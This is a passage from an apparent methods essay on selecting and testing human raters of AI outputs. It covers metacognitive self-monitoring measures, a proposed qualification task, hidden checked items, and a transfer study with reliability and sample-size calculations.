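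Requiring a degree is a sensible way to ensure that a rater knows something about the subject, but it doesn't guarantee good self-monitoring. Glenberg and Epstein found no self-monitoring advantage among experts in music and physics, and Fügener and colleagues cite research in which trained experts had less metaknowledge than novices. Self-reported expertise is an even weaker indicator of self-monitoring. When Steyvers and colleagues divided people by how well they thought they knew each topic, the AUC was 0.600 for the confident group and 0.579 for the others, and the data did not support a real difference.

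A better qualification task would have these features:

- **Items from each target field.** If raters will judge outputs about law and biology, they see checked AI outputs about both, and the organisation qualifies them for each field separately. This removes most of the need for transfer.
- **Items from fields the candidate has never studied.** These show whether her confidence drops when her accuracy does. The organisation should mix them in without labels, because a heading such as "outside your field" would tell her when to be unsure.
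- **The response format of the job.** A rater who will say whether one answer contains an error should practise that, and not choose between two answers. A single scale from "definitely wrong" to "definitely right" collects her verdict and her confidence together, the format with the higher reliability in Guggenmos's comparison.
- **Length and polish that don't predict correctness.** The organisation prepares a long and a short version of each output, with the same claims, and gives each candidate one of them at random. The difference between the share of long and the share of short outputs that she accepts shows how far length sways her.
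- **Separate scores.** Accuracy, confidence level and efficiency each get a score in every field. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) argues for reading sensitivity alongside d′ when comparing AI models too.

The drop in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar items is easier to measure than the M-ratio. If average confidence has the same reliability ρ and the same spread in both sets, and the two averages correlate at r, then

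reliability of the drop = (ρ − r) / (1 − r)

Given the reliability of 0.86 found for a 40-trial confidence game and a correlation of 0.60 between the two sets, the drop in confidence has a reliability of 0.65, compared with only about 0.30 for an M-ratio based on 40 items. A higher correlation would reduce this advantage: at 0.73, the drop would have a reliability of about 0.48. The drop also needs to be checked against accuracy, because a candidate who loses confidence on every unfamiliar topic, including ones she judges well, would send too much work to others.

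Test length is the main obstacle. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) gave 704 people a final test of six items and could not calculate an AUC for about 43% of them, because they got every item right or every item wrong. Laboratory trials take a few seconds, but reading a technical answer might take three minutes. At that rate, forty items from each of two target fields and forty from unfamiliar fields would take six hours. At the $35 an hour that the contractors for *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* earned, testing one candidate would cost $210.

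The organisation could spread the testing out. A first stage of 20 items per field, scored for accuracy, would remove the weakest candidates cheaply. The organisation could then hide checked items in the real work, say one in ten. After 2,000 items, a rater would have answered 200 checked ones over many days, drawn from the material she judges. Her scores would then measure her work directly, and the organisation could stop accepting her "sure" verdicts in any field where they proved unreliable.

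### A study of transfer

Hidden items would show how one organisation's raters perform, but not whether a qualification score could have predicted it. A study designed to answer that question could run as follows:

1. Recruit people with a background in one of four fields, for example law, biology, accounting and programming, in equal numbers.
2. In the first session, give each person 160 questions with known answers from their own field and collect confidence with every answer.
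3. At least a week later, give everyone the same 160 AI outputs, 40 from each field, in the format of a real rating job. Each field is then familiar to a quarter of the raters and unfamiliar to the rest, which separates the difficulty of the material from its unfamiliarity.
4. Have two specialists check every output independently beforehand, and drop any on which they cannot agree. Include errors that the models made on their own as well as planted ones, which may be easier to spot.
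5. Randomise the length of the outputs, as in the qualification task.
6. Preregister the analysis.

The M-ratio would be a poor outcome measure, because raters outside their field will often have a d′ far below the minimum of 1 that Rahnev recommends. A steadier measure is a rater's accuracy on the half of her verdicts she is surest of, minus her accuracy on all of them. For Ana, this gain is about 10 percentage points in her own field (from 75% to 85%) and about 2 points outside it (from 55% to 57%). If most raters resemble her, the gain will vary little between raters outside their fields, leaving little for any test to predict, so the drop in confidence should be a second outcome.

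The number of raters needed depends on the correlation expected between their observed scores. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 takes about 194 raters, and detecting one of 0.30 takes 85. The next table starts from the latent correlation instead and assumes that both scores are equally reliable.

| Reliability of both scores | Observed r (latent 0.40) | Raters needed | Observed r (latent 0.20) | Raters needed |
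|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 47 | 0.20 | 194 |
| 0.63 | 0.25 | 122 | 0.13 | 493 |
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 543 | 0.06 | about 2,180 |

The reliability of 0.63 is predicted for an M-ratio from 160 items and is optimistic when the sessions are on different days. A study of 200 people would therefore be enough to detect a moderate latent correlation if the scores were fairly reliable, but not a weak one. At three minutes per output, the second session would take each rater eight hours. At $35 an hour, that would cost $56,000 for 200 raters, before paying the specialists.

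The analysis should first predict the outcome from each person's accuracy and confidence level on the qualification questions and then check whether adding the M-ratio improves the prediction. Otherwise, the test of self-monitoring could look successful only because some raters are good at the work or cautious in general.

The results would also help explain why a qualification score fails to predict self-monitoring on AI outputs. If the score predicted self-monitoring in a rater's own field but not in others, the likely reason would be missing knowledge. If it predicted poorly even in her own field, either the score was too noisy or the cues she uses to judge her own accuracy were unreliable for AI text. The randomised lengths could help tell these apart, since a rater misled by length would be overconfident mainly on the long outputs.
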